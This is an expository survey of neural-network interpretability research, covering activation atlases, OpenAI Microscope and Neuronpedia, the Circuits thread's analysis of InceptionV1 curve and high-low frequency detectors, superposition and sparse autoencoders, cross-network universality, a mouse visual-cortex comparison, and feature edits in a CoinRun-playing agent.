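Averaging can produce a combination of activations that never occurred. If a layer has two neurons and a cell contains two lists, (2, 0) and (0, 2), their average is (1, 1), with both neurons moderately active, although only one fired in each photograph. The image for the cell will then show a blend. A clustering algorithm would avoid part of this problem, since its averages lie close to real groups of activations. Carter and colleagues tried three such algorithms but kept the grid because they subjectively judged the clustered images less interpretable. That is an understandable choice for a tool meant for people to look at. But since they chose the method partly for the clarity of its images, that clarity is not independent evidence that the network's concepts are clear.

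Flattening 512 dimensions into two distorts distances. Carter and colleagues traced paths across the finished map, one from a single person to a crowd and another from water to rocky cliffs, but they did not know what these paths looked like in the original space. A different layout algorithm, other settings or a coarser grid could also have produced a different map.

The atlas also depends on the sample of photographs used to make it. If the network responds oddly to something missing from the sample, no cell will show it, which matters a great deal to anyone looking for rare failures. The atlas also leaves out any combination of features that did not appear in the sample.

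Two atlases are hard to compare. Similar features land in unrelated places on the maps of two layers, and Carter and colleagues admitted that it was hard to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different networks. Atlases therefore give little help to an engineer who wants to know what changed when a network was retrained. The images also share the general weaknesses of feature visualization. The experiments in Tübingen tested images made for single channels, so they don't show how well an outsider can read an atlas.

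OpenAI nevertheless said that atlases had worked better than expected and had made it more optimistic that people could interpret vision networks "in a strong sense". The patches support the more modest conclusion that some combinations of activations have a meaning people can recognise and use.

### A permanent page for every neuron

An atlas shows typical combinations of neurons but does not show the individual neurons in them. OpenAI Microscope was a website that did, with standard pictures of every significant layer and neuron in a set of well-known image networks, including InceptionV1, AlexNet and a ResNet. OpenAI's announcement gives the number of networks as eight in its opening sentence and as nine further down. InfoQ (2020) reported eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine networks and millions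 of images.

Each network appeared as a diagram of connected layers, and a visitor could open a layer to see its neurons. The site stored several kinds of picture, which Synced (2020) described:

- a feature visualization for each neuron;
- dataset examples, the pieces of training photographs that excited the neuron most;
- synthetic tuning curves, which plot how strongly the neuron responds to a family of artificial test patterns, a method borrowed from neuroscience;
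- DeepDream images, from the older technique that excites a whole layer.

The tuning curves added information about moderate responses, which a picture of the maximum leaves out.

The announcement gives an example of the kind of claim the site was meant to help check. A researcher might say that neuron 447 in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (neuron 373) and a window detector (neuron 237), both in mixed4b. Before Microscope, a sceptical colleague would have had to load the network, find the three neurons and generate the pictures. The colleague might also have loaded the wrong network, because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. Microscope gave each neuron a permanent link, so researchers could link their claims to the material needed to check them.

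Readers can use the linked pictures to check whether neuron 373 responds to wheels and whether it also responds to something else. To confirm that the car neuron is built from it, they have to look at the weights connecting the two neurons.

OpenAI said that Microscope cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. Someone who has to wait several minutes for each picture will not browse, and the team credited the quicker feedback with the discovery of unexpected features, including the texture-boundary neurons that Schubert analysed. Generating images of every neuron in a network can also take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, and a student without that equipment could now use OpenAI's results. The Microscope site, as quoted in The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020), described its main value as "persistent, shared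 artifacts to facilitate long-term comparative study of these models". It also mentioned that even this small set of networks contained hundreds of thousands of neurons.

When OpenAI launched Microscope, it planned to add more networks and techniques within months. In August 2026 its announcement still linked to the site, but OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether it still maintains it. Other people have meanwhile made their own catalogues of InceptionV1, one of the networks in Microscope. One catalogue has pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, which show an optimised image for a neuron and the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most, and mark the part of each photograph that matters. Youngjin Shin's playground, named *Feature Visualization* after the 2017 article, covers more than 1,500 of the network's units.

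### Catalogues for language models

Most interpretability research has since moved from images to text, and so have the catalogues. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a dataset example is a passage of text that marks the words where a neuron fires. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope (2022) showed the passages that most activate each neuron in a range of language models. OpenAI produced its own catalogue for GPT-2, one of its early language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the programmer Simon Willison describes how OpenAI had GPT-4 analyse what individual neurons in GPT-2 respond to. OpenAI's Neuron viewer displays such explanations alongside passages from several ranges of activation, not only the highest.

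Neuronpedia is the closest successor to Microscope. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he began it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with data from OpenAI and Neuroscope. At first it was partly a game in which visitors explained neurons. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

In early 2024 Neuronpedia dropped the game and switched from cataloguing neurons to cataloguing the features of sparse autoencoders, since a page about a neuron is of limited use if the neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. *Announcing Neuronpedia* presents the new version as a place to host these autoencoders, with a page of data for each feature. OpenAI made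 a similar change. Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, reported that OpenAI had split GPT-4's activations into 16 million patterns and released an interactive tool for exploring features.

As of 2026, visitors to Neuronpedia can search more than 50 million features and other directions, in models from GPT-2 Small to recent ones by Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. As on Microscope, every feature has its own link. Visitors can also type in text to see how a feature responds, or strengthen the feature and watch the model's output change. A reader who doubts an explanation can therefore try to disprove it, rather than only look at finished pictures.

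Individual neurons have become something of a minority interest, and their catalogues have aged. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, note that Neuroscope has not kept up with newer models and that Neuronpedia was not designed mainly for neurons. They add a technical problem. A neuron in InceptionV1 outputs one number that is never negative, so it makes sense to collect the photographs with the highest values. Many recent language models have neurons that multiply two numbers, a gate g and an input u:

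activation = Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If g is 1 and u is 2, the activation is about 1.46. If g is −1 and u is −2, it is about 0.54. Both activations are positive but may occur in entirely different sentences, so GLUScope collects examples separately for each of the four sign combinations.

Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate this on a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose outgoing weights make the model more likely to predict the word "again". When g and u were both positive, they found no pattern in the strongest examples. When both were negative, which happened about 17 per cent of the time, "again" was often the correct or a plausible next word in the strongest examples, for instance just after "once". A catalogue of only the highest activations would not have shown this pattern. GLUScope has pages for only a few selected neurons because there are too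 many to look at them all, but anyone can generate pages for others from the published data.

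## Reading an algorithm from the weights: the curve detectors of InceptionV1

A page in Microscope can show that a neuron responds to cars, but finding out how the network recognises a car requires reading the weights. The Clarity team and a few collaborators published their attempts to do this in the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Several came out after Olah had left OpenAI. Distill, the journal that hosted the series, asked what would happen if people went through InceptionV1 one neuron at a time and tried to understand each neuron and its connections. It judged the network large but still small enough for a group to work through.

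The thread was also an experiment in publishing. Each article covered a single circuit or a small family of neurons, an unusually narrow subject for a machine learning paper, and Distill asked readers to treat the results as early exploratory research. Distill planned to print critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields between the articles, but the thread's page lists nine articles and no comments. Most of the discussion took place in an open chat group, which had more than 600 members by January 2021.

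### Three speculative claims

In *Zoom In*, the opening article, Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations, and people can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

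Olah and colleagues called the claims deliberately speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong claim clearly even if it might also prove wrong. They also thought circuits research could continue if universality proved false, though researchers would then have to study each important network from scratch.

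Researchers already disagreed about the first claim. Many took it for granted that networks contain neurons for edges, ears and wheels. Others believed that networks respond mostly to texture and small local patterns, so a supposed dog neuron might really be a fur neuron. Olah and colleagues proposed to settle such questions as natural scientists do, by making claims about particular neurons that experiments could refute. Others in the field wanted benchmarks or user studies, but these measure whether a method is useful, and a useful method can still give a false account of the network.

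### Why curves

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues explained that they chose these neurons partly because they fall between the features that everyone accepts and those that sceptics doubt. Hardly anyone disputes that networks detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complex. They also chose them because curves are easy to draw, which makes experiments easy to run, and because the neurons are only a few layers from the input, so a person can trace every connection back to the pixels.

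The article focuses on ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, but is tuned to a different orientation. For example, one responds most to an arch and another to a bowl. Nobody designed these neurons to detect curves, and ImageNet has no "curve" class.

Cammarata and colleagues separated four meanings of "this neuron detects curves." Causality means that curves themselves make the neuron fire, not something that tends to accompany them. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and purity means that it has no second function. Family means that the ten neurons together cover all orientations. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments for these claims. Four depend on showing images to the network, and three on reading its weights.

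### What the neurons do with images

The first argument comes from feature visualization. Every image made to excite one of these neurons contained curves, even when the team used the diversity term to make the images differ. The neurons are therefore unlikely to be responding to something else that occurs near curves, or about equally to two unrelated things. The method would still miss a weaker response to something else.

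For the second argument, the team looked at photographs from across the full range of activations of one neuron, 3b:379. It responded most strongly to curves like those in its visualization, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Straight lines left it close to its threshold, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees inhibited it most.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated 3b:379 showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the team calculated attributions, in this case each earlier neuron's activation times its weight to 3b:379. They then made images from the neurons with large attributions, and these images showed curves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the strong inputs to 3b:379 are line and curve detectors, and an image made from them is likely to contain curves whatever the photograph shows.

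Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. At high activations, nearly all the images were curves of the right kind. But the neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and weak and zero responses are so much more common than strong ones that most of the images that counted as curves fell among them. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and for the same reason did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

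They gave a different measure, which weights each activation a by its probability:

contribution of a = a · p(a)

A single response of 500 then counts as much as a hundred responses of 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to mislabelled images and to noise that makes the neuron misfire. Some images were certainly mislabelled, because after hundreds of them Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Even so, 55 per cent is modest for a neuron with only one function, and the explanation for the other 45 per cent relies partly on the images made from the neuron's inputs.

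The third argument uses drawn curves, which avoid the labelling problem because their radius and orientation are known. The best of them activated the neurons by as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight edges produced a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. Sharp corners produced a weaker response than curves, but the response grew as the team gradually rounded them off. The neurons therefore respond to curvature, and their behaviour can be explained without reference to clocks or other familiar objects.

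The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely see could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues called the neurons fragile and expected adversarial changes to disrupt them more.

For the fourth argument, the team took photographs that activated one neuron and rotated them a little at a time. As that neuron stopped firing, the one tuned to the next orientation started. If the ten neurons detected ten different things that all happened to look curved, there would be no reason for them to fire in this order.

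They cover the circle unevenly, though, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, examined the gaps with sparse autoencoders and tested the resulting features on the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations for which no neuron existed. This supports the family claim with a second method, although Gorton had discussed the work with Olah and presented it as an early report of examples. The result also suggests that the team's list of ten was incomplete because the team had looked mainly at single neurons, whereas the missing detectors were directions spread over several.

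### How the network assembles a curve

Most of the strong inputs to these neurons come from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before, mixed3a. The connection is a five-by-five convolution, with a square of 25 weights for each pair of neurons. If a_c(u, v) is the activation of earlier neuron c at row u and column v of the square, and W_c(u, v) is the corresponding weight, the later neuron's activation is

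a = max(0, Σ_c Σ_u Σ_v W_c(u, v) · a_c(u, v) + b)

The sums run over all earlier neurons and, for each one, a grid of weights with five rows and five columns. When the team displayed the 25 weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights formed a curve, surrounded by zeros or small negative numbers. At each point along its curve, the later neuron responds to a short piece of curve that runs in the right direction. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along the same path.

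An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a later neuron responds to arches and has only two inputs, an early arch detector and an early bowl detector. The weights from the early arch detector are

```
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

The early bowl detector has a weight of −1 wherever the grid above has a 1, and the constant b is −2. Here is what happens with four images:

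| Image | Early arch detector | Early bowl detector | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch along the path | 2 in all five cells | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 |
| Flatter arch that meets the path in three cells | 2 in three cells | 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Straight line across the top row | 0.5 in three cells | 0.5 in three cells | 1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Bowl whose base lies in the top row | 0 | 2 in three cells | −6 − 2 = −8 | 0 |

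The straight line excites both early detectors a little, and their contributions cancel. Without the negative weights, a strong enough line could activate the arch neuron. Inhibition probably also explains why InceptionV1's curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees in layer mixed3a but not in mixed3b. The team called these weak responses echoes.

The fifth argument for curve detection is that a person can read this procedure from the weights and finds no sign of a second one. This is more direct evidence against a hidden second function than photographs can provide, because a second function would need its own weights. But Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. The published grids are also slightly simplified. InceptionV1 compresses the earlier layer into a small number of channels, sets negative values to zero,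 and then applies the five-by-five weights. To make the grids, the team multiplied the compression weights by the five-by-five weights and ignored the step that sets negative values to zero.

### What later neurons do with curves, and a replica made by hand

The sixth argument is that later neurons use the curve detectors' output as would be expected if it represented curves. In InceptionV1, the curve detectors' strongest connections lead to detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and the weights match the position of each curve in the larger shape. A circle detector, for instance, responds to curves of suitable orientation around a centre. This makes it unlikely that the neurons only look like curve detectors to people but have an unrelated function in the network.

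The last argument is a test of the explanation itself. Someone who studies weights for long enough can probably find a plausible story in them, but it may leave out something essential. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network with weights set by hand, using only the main ideas from InceptionV1. Olah made the first version and Cammarata extended it, without training the network or copying the original weights. The natural circuit has about 50,000 parameters. In its first layers, simple edge filters feed into line detectors, lines combine into early curves, and lines and early curves combine into the ten neurons.

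The team then showed both sets of neurons drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. The hand-made neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did. The procedure the researchers described is therefore sufficient to detect curves, which they could not have shown by inspecting the original weights alone.

The replica handled varied colours and textures less well than the original. Many of the small weights in InceptionV1 may exist to handle that variety, and if so, the written explanation omits part of what makes the natural neurons useful on photographs. The match on drawn curves also does not show how accurately the whole network would classify photographs with the hand-made neurons in place. Goh's stricter standard requires that a readable version be able to replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. By that standard the replica is an approximation, though an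 impressive one for a circuit of this size.

### Rotated copies

Understanding 50,000 parameters one at a time would probably be too much work for anyone. The task was manageable because the ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, and so are many of the neurons that feed into them. This symmetry reduced how much there was to understand by a factor of about 50.

The technical term is equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the standard definition. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set,

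f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the part of the image around some position, and f(x) is the list of ten activations (curve₁, curve₂, …, curve₁₀). On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image, and on the right, it shifts every activation in the list by one or more places. If the ten detectors were evenly spaced, a turn of 36 degrees would move each activation to the next neuron in the family. The real detectors satisfy the equation only approximately because of the gaps.

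The weights show the same symmetry. If T replaces each neuron by its rotated counterpart, then

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

and the square of 25 weights turns as well. When the team had explained how the network builds an arch detector, they had most of the explanation for a bowl detector too.

Rotated copies of the same feature are common in the early layers. Olah and colleagues also found circle detectors at many sizes and neurons that each respond to the same pattern in a different hue. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs are more common than rotated copies. Convolution builds in copies of each feature at different positions, but the other symmetries emerged in training.

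The team predicted that if training tends to produce rotated copies, a network forced to have them should learn similar features. They trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated versions. They did not tune it and its accuracy was abysmal, but it still developed families of detectors for curves, object boundaries and the direction of fur. Because the prediction could have failed, this result is stronger evidence than another example from InceptionV1 would be, though the researchers had to judge by eye that the features matched.

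In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) found a similar regularity with different methods. In their experiments on synthetic images, a single matrix could explain how a network's activations changed as the images rotated. They then built this symmetry into sparse autoencoders and obtained features that were more useful for other tasks. For the ten curve detectors, such a matrix would mostly move each activation along the list.

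### Dog heads from the left and the right

Because curve detection is simple, explaining it might not convince a sceptic that more complex features also have a readable mechanism. Olah and colleagues therefore described a second circuit, which spans four layers and recognises dog heads. Many of InceptionV1's neurons help distinguish between kinds of dog.

Over three layers of the network, one group of neurons responds to heads that face left and a mirrored group to heads that face right. The two groups inhibit each other at each step, so a clear view from one side suppresses the neurons for the other. Neurons in the circuit's last layer take positive input from both groups and respond to either view. The team called this pattern "unioning over cases". It is more elaborate than the easy way to recognise a head from any angle, which would be to look for fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement.

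The spatial arrangement of the weights fits this account. Head detectors excite the neurons for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. In the last step, the positive weights for the two views extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts of left-facing and right-facing heads can meet at the same point.

This structure is more surprising than a curve made of smaller curves, but the evidence for it is weaker. Other connections bypass the two pathways, and Olah and colleagues did not say how much those connections contribute. They planned to test the account by editing the weights and to publish the results in a separate article. None of the nine articles in the thread is about that test. Someone could run it by removing the inhibition between the two pathways and checking whether left-facing heads begin to excite neurons for right-facing ones.

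### A feature nobody had predicted

Another worry is that researchers who look for familiar features, such as curves, may find only those. The team's best answer is the high-low frequency detectors, which it came across while going systematically through the early layers of InceptionV1. These fifteen neurons in mixed3a respond when one side of a small patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives examples from photographs, such as a hummingbird's tiny feathers against a blurred background. A sharp object in front of an unfocused background produces this contrast, so the neurons probably help the network find where objects end. They also fire where no object ends, for instance between the brushed metal and the shiny screen of a music player.

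The network could have built these neurons in at least two ways. It could have combined earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction. Or it could have taken general detectors for fine and coarse patterns, which have no direction, and placed them on opposite sides. To find out, the researchers simplified the weights from an earlier layer, conv2d2, by non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. With two patterns the approximation is

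W ≈ s_H c_Hᵀ + s_L c_Lᵀ

where c_H and c_L are mixtures of earlier neurons, with no negative entries, and s_H and s_L give the positions at which each mixture excites or inhibits the detector. One mixture turned out to respond to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, almost regardless of direction. Their positions were close to mirror images. Wherever one excited the detector, the other inhibited it. The second explanation was therefore mostly right, although a few earlier neurons did not fit it neatly.

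The researchers used artificial patterns of known fineness to confirm the roles of the two mixtures. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to the fifteen detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of these respond regardless of which side has the fine detail, as one would expect if only the presence of a change matters.

Unlike with curve detectors, the researchers had no explanation ready when they found these neurons. They had to work one out from the images and weights, and it correctly predicted how the neurons would respond to new patterns. The neurons still detect a visual property that people can describe in a sentence. A feature that nobody could put into words might be much harder to recognise, and this kind of inspection could miss it altogether.

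### Months of work on ten neurons

The team first estimated that studying the curve family would take a week. It took months, and by the end they thought a complete investigation would fill a book. They split their planned paper into three, on behaviour, circuits and a comparison between networks. The thread contains only the first two, so the family that the team studied most thoroughly never got the full comparison that would have tested the third claim.

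Cammarata and colleagues argued that a visualization and some photographs would be enough for most neurons, so the work need not always be this slow. They had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and spent the months confirming and extending that first impression. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one family of neurons, and the same article describes a neuron for which the first impression would have been wrong. Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, looks like a detector of upward curves that also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The team admitted that whether to call it a curve detector was a matter of judgement.

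Selection is a more serious problem than speed. The ten curve detectors make up about 0.1 per cent of InceptionV1's neurons, and the team chose them partly because they were easy to study. For the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues selected further, picking four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing, and said they did this to make the circuit as simple as possible. They did the same with a circuit for colour. This is reasonable in teaching, but the diagrams therefore don't show how tidy a typical circuit is.

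The team had a partial answer to this objection. A separate article in the thread sorted all the neurons in the first five layers into groups, so the curve detectors were not the only neurons examined there. In the Tübingen experiments, channels chosen at random gave almost the same results as channels chosen for their clarity, though those experiments tested images rather than explanations of weights. Olah and colleagues also believed, after thousands of hours of study, that most neurons or other directions in the network are understandable. They may be right, but they did not report a count from a random sample. A better test would be to pick neurons at random, have one group write down what each does and how the network builds it, and have another group try to disprove those explanations.

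The case study is strong evidence that a trained network can contain neurons with a recognisable meaning, and that the weights producing them can follow a procedure that a person can find, write down and largely reproduce. The evidence comes from visualizations, photographs, drawings, rotations, weights and a working replica. Several of these fail in different ways, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. The study does not establish how much of the network resembles these ten neurons, and even the early layers contain exceptions. The team could not assign one neuron in conv2d1 to any group. Four years later, Gorton's autoencoder split it into several features, including detectors for brightness gradients in different directions and for colour contrasts.

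## How far the findings carry: mixed neurons, other networks and other tasks

Neurons like the unclassified one in conv2d1 also appear elsewhere. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that networks often contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and called them a major challenge for circuits research. Their example was neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This is the neuron in layer mixed4e whose visualizations had shown cats, foxes and cars in 2017.

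In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) concluded that neuron 4e:55 fires if there is a cat or if there is a car. They rejected the explanation that it detects something all of these have in common, based on feature visualization. A cat's eyes look a little like headlights, for instance, but whiskers would not help a neuron detect pairs of round lights. The images made for 4e:55 contain a complete cat's head, including whiskers, and also the chrome and corners of a car.

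### Twenty-five connections in one weight

When two neurons have one meaning each, a person can interpret the weight between them directly, as with a wheel neuron that excites a car neuron. If each neuron has five meanings, the same weight links every meaning of the first to every meaning of the second, which makes 25 connections. Some of these are useful to the network and others may be accidents, and the weight doesn't show which.

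Suppose 4e:55 excited a hypothetical later neuron that responds to both taxis and tigers. The connection might carry evidence about cars, cats or both. A chain of three neurons with five meanings each would have 125 combinations to consider. Olah and colleagues could still describe each thing that makes a mixed neuron fire, and reason about its circuits to some extent. They hoped that researchers would eventually "unfold" a network into one with pure features, or train networks that never formed mixed neurons.

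### How a layer can hold more features than neurons

The team based its explanation for mixed neurons on what happens to the car feature after layer mixed4c, which has a car neuron. The next layer spreads the feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of having its own car neuron as one would expect. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it lets a network save neurons for more important tasks.

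A small invented example shows how it can work. Two neurons, with activations n₁ and n₂, have to represent three features: spaniels, terriers and cars. A spaniel sets n₁ to 2, a terrier sets n₂ to 2, and a car sets both to 2. Three neurons in the next layer recover the features with these formulas:

spaniel = max(0, n₁ − n₂)
terrier = max(0, n₂ − n₁)
car = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 2)

| In the image | n₁, n₂ | Spaniel | Terrier | Car |
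|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spaniel and terrier together | 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The scheme works unless both dogs appear at the same spot, in which case the network detects a car and no dogs. The tradeoff is worthwhile if this rarely happens.

Larger layers have far more room. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number of directions that are almost perpendicular can grow exponentially with n. Suppose each feature j has a direction dⱼ of length 1 and a strength fⱼ, and the layer's activations are the sum of all the fⱼdⱼ. Measuring the activations x along the direction of feature i then gives

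dᵢ · x = fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} fⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from other features. The interference stays small if few features are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

In 2020 the case for superposition consisted of this geometric argument and one striking circuit. Superposition plausibly explained why mixed neurons form, but it didn't give researchers a way to separate the features within them.

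### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Sparse autoencoders, the main remedy so far, came later and mostly from work on language models. An autoencoder of this kind learns to rewrite each list of activations x as

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength and b is a constant list. The strengths are never negative, and there are usually several times as many features as neurons. In its basic form, training minimises

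‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalizes errors in the copy, and the second penalizes the use of features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each activation with only a few. In the invented example, it could represent a car as a spaniel plus a terrier, each with strength 2, for a penalty of 4λ. A separate car direction, halfway between the two neurons, would need a strength of about 2.83, for a penalty of about 2.83λ. If cars are common enough in the data, training therefore favors a car feature.

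Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. They had two to eight times as many features as there were neurons, and were trained on five billion activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. The autoencoders found the missing curve detectors, though Gorton did not say how many. They also split a boundary neuron that preferred fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

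The most informative case is neuron 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on the λ that the researcher chooses.

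InceptionV1 splits these layers into parallel branches with different sizes of convolution, and to save computing, Gorton's autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the five-by-five branch. Gorton had assumed that a feature would mostly stay in one branch, but in a later autoencoder for the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weights in that branch, and some had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so they were a favourable place to start. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work with examples of features spread across layers, but notes that an overview of the whole network is still missing.

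Gorton's examples show that some neurons that seemed impossible to interpret do contribute to interpretable features. The main results stop at layer mixed3b, well before neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, so they don't cover the team's best-known examples of mixed neurons.

### Other image networks

Olah and colleagues imagined that if the universality claim was true in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" that would hold across models. Their evidence was a couple of simple features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which they found in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, networks that differ considerably in design. They also saw such features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks that they trained from scratch.

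Two neurons in different networks may behave alike without representing the same thing. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same photographs, so a high correlation between two neurons is weak evidence that they represent the same feature. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to establish what a feature is in each network, and then to check that the same pattern of weights produces it. Two networks could compute similar features with different circuits, in which case an explanation of one circuit would not apply to the other.

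The team came closest to meeting this standard with the high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports families of them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. In each network, the detectors were single neurons that together covered all directions. AlexNet trained on Places photographs also had some candidates.

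The researchers then repeated their analysis of the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the ResNet. In all three, the detectors again combined one component for fine patterns with another for coarse ones, in nearly mirror-image positions. InceptionV1 compresses the earlier layer into a few channels at this point, which could favour a simple division into components. The same division appeared in networks without this compression, so InceptionV1's design is less likely to explain it.

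This is evidence that a circuit can recur across networks, but it covers only one short circuit in an early layer, and all the networks learned from photographs. The team did not publish a similar comparison for dog heads or any other complex feature.

### Matches in animal brains

Neuroscientists already believed that animals have neurons for curves, so finding them in a network was encouraging but predicted nothing new about animals. High-low frequency detectors were more interesting, because some neuroscientists told the team that brains might contain them too. Olah and colleagues wrote that if biologists discovered a feature after it had been found in a network, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

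Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something similar in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded neurons in the first area of the cortex that processes vision. They then trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response, and used the networks to make 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85 per cent of its maximum. This method is close to feature visualization with the diversity term, with the advantage that the researchers could show the images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best single image.

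Many neurons responded most strongly to a fixed pattern in one part of their area of view and, in the other part, to a texture that could shift without weakening the response. For about 77 per cent of the 1,200 neurons analysed, the shifting texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues suggested that such neurons help find the edges of objects, and the OpenAI team thought its detectors did the same.

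The resemblance is not exact, since InceptionV1's detectors don't need a fixed pattern on the coarse side. The mouse study was also not independent of the earlier discussion, because one of its authors is Sophia Sanborn, whom Olah and colleagues had thanked in 2020 for exploring links between their work and neuroscience. But the study was designed to find out which changes to an image a neuron tolerates, and the tests on live animals make it unlikely that the pattern is just an artifact of the predictive networks. The match is between features, and it is still unknown whether mice build them from separate fine and coarse components, as the image networks do.

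### A network that plays a game

All these networks classify images. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied the methods to a network that plays a video game, trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a network learns from rewards. In the game, CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies and circular saws to reach a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. At every step the network received one image of 64 by 64 pixels and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of its chance of success. After about two billion training steps, it failed only about one level in 200.

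The third of the network's five convolutional layers had readable features for coins, saws and enemies. To find them, the researchers estimated how much each activation contributed to the predicted chance of success and reduced the results to a few directions. This let them see why individual predictions went wrong. In one case, the prediction jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature.

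They tested these readings by editing the weights. If v is the direction of the saw feature and h the activations, the edited network in effect replaces h with

h′ = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

which removes the part of h that lies along v. If they had read v correctly, the agent should now run into saws and otherwise play as before. Over 10,000 levels, the share it lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, and losses to enemies did not increase. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the losses to them from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. Losses to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

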